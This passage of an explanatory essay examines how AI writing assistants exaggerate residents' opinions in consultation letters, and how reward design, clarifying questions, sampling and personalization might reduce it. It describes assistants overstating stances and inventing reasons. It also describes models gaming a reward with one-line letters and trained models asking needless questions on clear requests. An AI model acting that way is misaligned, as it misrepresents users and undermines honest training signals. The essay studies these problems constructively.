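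Selecting drafts this way cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. This is a good result given how rough the predictions were. Those from the model that read bullet points were off by 9.3 points on average, more than the exaggeration they were meant to correct. Such errors partly cancel out over hundreds of writers, but an individual resident could still get a worse letter than before.

Writers also liked the drafts chosen by the reward models less. They strictly preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases when the reward models had chosen it, compared with 58.9% when it was written as usual. Röttger and colleagues think this is because the selected drafts had also lost some of what writers like. Compared with the usual drafts, the AI's boost to how confident writers seemed was 27.3% smaller, to clarity 26.9% smaller, and to apparent knowledge 16.7% smaller.

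The drafts became less clear even though nobody had told the system to make them so. Readers who found a writer extreme also tended to find them confident (a correlation of 0.60), clear (0.52) and, less often, knowledgeable (0.28). A letter that drops "perhaps" and ends on a firm demand makes its writer seem all of these, so the least extreme of ten drafts is also likely to be among the less confident and less clear. Among the other impressions readers formed, those most strongly correlated with extremity generally changed the most.

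Some of the lost popularity may be a sign of success, since writers have less reason to switch to a draft that resembles their own paragraph. The method could also choose only among drafts the AI had already written. A clear, well-informed and moderate letter is surely possible, and a model trained to write one might lose less of what writers value.

### A reward for the letter

To train a model in this way, the developer needs a score that covers more than exaggeration. A simple version adds quality and subtracts three kinds of fault:

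*R* = *Q* − *aE* − *bI* − *cN*

Here *Q* is the letter's quality out of 10, *E* is the absolute stance error in points, *I* is the number of invented reasons and *N* is the number of needless questions. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set the penalty for each fault.

Suppose the resident types only "Write my opinion on closing Main Street", and would privately rate the closure at 30. One assistant guesses that they are against it and immediately writes a forceful letter. A second asks which side they are on and their main reason, then writes a shorter letter that adds one reason the resident didn't give. A third asks the same question and three unnecessary ones, then writes a very accurate letter. The numbers are invented.

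| | Writes at once | One question | Four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (*Q*) | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Stance error (*E*) | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Invented reasons (*I*) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Needless questions (*N*) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| *R* with *a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.25, *c* = 1 | **7.25** | 6.35 | 3.9 |
| *R* with *a* = 0.2, *b* = 1, *c* = 1 | 2 | **4.4** | 3.6 |
| *R* with *a* = 0.2, *b* = 1, *c* = 0.5 | 2 | 4.4 | **5.1** |

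When the penalties for misstating the resident are low, the polished guess scores highest. If those penalties are quadrupled, the single question scores highest. If the penalty for needless questions is then halved, the assistant that questions people at length does. Choosing between the positions in this debate therefore partly means choosing how heavily to penalise each fault. Someone who thinks the assistant should write as asked would set *b* close to zero, at least for opinions, because they see nothing wrong with the assistant supplying a reason the resident accepts.

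Models also learn to raise their scores in ways the developer didn't intend. A model could avoid inventing reasons by writing one-line letters, so *Q* has to penalize letters with too little content to be useful. A biased grader would distort the letters more subtly. GPT-5.4 tended to read moderate disagreement as strong disagreement, so a model trained with it as the grader would learn to make opponents' letters too mild.

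### Scoring the whole conversation

The scores in the table apply only if the grader scores each assistant after it has written the letter. If the grader sees only the first reply, the two assistants that ask have produced only a question. If that question gets 1 for quality and no deductions, the assistant that writes at once wins with all three sets of weights, by 7.25 to 1 or 2 to 1 depending on the weights.

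Zhang, Knox and Choi have raters judge a question only after they have answered it and seen the next reply. They also keep the preferences of people who meant different things by the same request. Suppose ten residents type "Write my opinion", and five of them oppose the closure. An immediate letter can suit at most five, while a question followed by a letter can suit all ten, so the question scores higher. If all ten type "I'm against it", both approaches can suit everyone, and the method breaks the tie in favour of the direct answer to discourage needless questions.

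Tests of the method used simulated users, fairly small models and factual questions, such as ones about "football", which means different sports to different people. Models trained this way scored 4% to 5% higher than those given standard preference training on a combined measure of how accurately and completely they covered the answers people wanted. Their judgements about whether to ask at all were 3% more accurate. These modest gains came from changing only when the rating takes place.

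Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a model's replies for their effect on later turns. During training, a second model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply. The reply's reward is the average score of the conversations it leads to. The score rises with success at the task and with a model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and falls with the amount of text the user has to read and write. A question can therefore earn a high reward if it leads to a better document sooner.

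Wu and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B like this and had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the trained model, the original, or the original with an instruction to ask questions. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original, and spent 10.4% less time. They were also 15.6% faster than those who used the original with the instruction. One participant said the model with the instruction "asked me the same questions over and over", and another complained that the one without it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

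This suggests that people don't mind questions that help, which is encouraging for an assistant that asks before it writes. But the training rewarded documents for resembling existing Medium articles, and nobody checked whether the participants' personal statements were accurate. For letters to a city, the developer would have to replace the resemblance part of the reward with something like *E* and *I*, and give the simulated resident a real person's record to answer from.

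### More variety, or more of the user

Other methods try to undo the sameness that preference training causes. One is verbalized sampling, which Röttger and colleagues used to get their ten drafts. A model asked for one joke about coffee may tell the same joke every time. With verbalized sampling, the prompt asks for five jokes and the probability of each, which makes the model more likely to include less typical ones. In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request produces, and human ratings 25.7% higher.

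Verbalized sampling may work just as well without the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as just asking for many answers, or worse. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o scored 92.8% for coverage when simply asked for up to 100 answers and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling.

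Developers can also train a model to give more varied answers. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several methods. Spectrum Tuning trains a model on many different valid answers, DivPO keeps good but rare answers when selecting training data, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Surprise suits a short story, but a surprising reason in the resident's letter is probably invented. Variety helps these letters mainly when something then chooses among the drafts according to what the user thinks, as the two reward models did.

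A model that learns from the user's writing seems more promising. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) found that personalized suggestions often kept a writer's level of formality, rhythm and habitual hedges, while ordinary suggestions defaulted to a professional, enthusiastic tone. If an assistant has learned that the resident writes "mostly" and "on the whole", it is less likely to delete the "mostly" from "mostly against".

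But personalization can make people less careful. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personalization Paradox*, had 46 people read two opposing articles on a topic such as vaping and then write an argumentative essay with suggestions from an AI. For about half of them, the AI based its suggestions only on the passages they had highlighted, and they knew this. This group highlighted more and read for longer than the others, but edited less, relied more on the AI and felt less ownership of the essay. Highlighting had become a way of "feeding the AI" instead of a way to understand the articles. The study was small, and highlights are a cruder guide to someone's views than years of their letters. Still, a resident may well check a letter less closely if it sounds like them.

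Learning someone's opinions is riskier than learning their style, because opinions change more easily. Suppose the resident has made ten statements about car-free streets that average 70, and then their mother moves to a flat beside the number 14 stop, which lowers their stance on such plans to 30. If the assistant estimates their opinion by averaging the statements on record, one new statement at 30 lowers the estimate only to 66, and it would take ten to lower it to 50. If the assistant also drafts each letter from its estimate, and the resident sends the drafts unchanged, the record will never include a statement at 30, and the assistant will keep expressing the resident's old opinion in a style they recognise as their own.

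Giving recent statements more weight would help, but not when the resident has changed their mind since the last statement or has never mentioned the street in question. It seems better for the assistant to learn how the resident writes from their past texts, and to ask what they think each time.

### When asking becomes a habit

Training a model to ask for clarification can make it ask more often even when a request is clear. Wu and colleagues tested their model, without further training, on questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

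Askell and Carlsmith worry that training a model on a narrow rule might change its general picture of what kind of assistant it is. If so, a blanket rule to ask before writing any opinion could do wider damage. The model might learn that a question is always the safe reply, and then ask a hotel guest who has just called the breakfast cold how they felt about it, or ask a resident with a finished letter whether they had considered the other side.

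The remedy is probably to train on contrasting examples. For every example in which the assistant asks which side the resident takes, the developer could include one in which the resident has already said and the assistant writes at once, and one in which the assistant only corrects a draft. Some examples should be hard to classify, such as a request that states no side but follows a long complaint about the plan. Explaining the reason for asking may also help, because Askell and Carlsmith expect a model to generalize better from rules it understands than from unexplained ones.

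They also accept that firm rules make sense where mistakes are serious enough. That is a good argument for a strict rule against inventing what a witness saw. The rule is easy to state and rarely hinders honest users. Whether the assistant should ask the user about a consultation letter depends on too many details for a strict rule.

### Why developers may not bother

Röttger and colleagues conclude that unless someone finds a way to separate the distortions users like from those they dislike, developers "will have little incentive" to train less distortive assistants. A company that adopted their method would have to generate ten drafts instead of one, and its users would like the result less, so a competitor that didn't adopt it could win them over. Most of the benefit would go to officials who read the letters and to other residents, who aren't the company's customers in this exchange.

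OpenAI says it intends to optimize its models' replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent using them that doesn't benefit users. This doesn't settle how to train the behaviour, because a user who prefers a more forceful letter may seem to have benefited from it. But the same user may say, when asked in general, that they don't want AI to make their views look more extreme.

Companies have more incentive to train an assistant to ask questions than to tone letters down, since people in the CollabLLM experiment were faster and more satisfied with an assistant that asked. A company could train its assistant to ask about the resident's side for purely commercial reasons and still let it exaggerate the answer. One inexpensive compromise would be to show the resident a firmer and a milder letter side by side and let them pick. This would keep the forceful version available to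 those who mean it, but general warnings changed little, so a developer should test whether people really compare the two.
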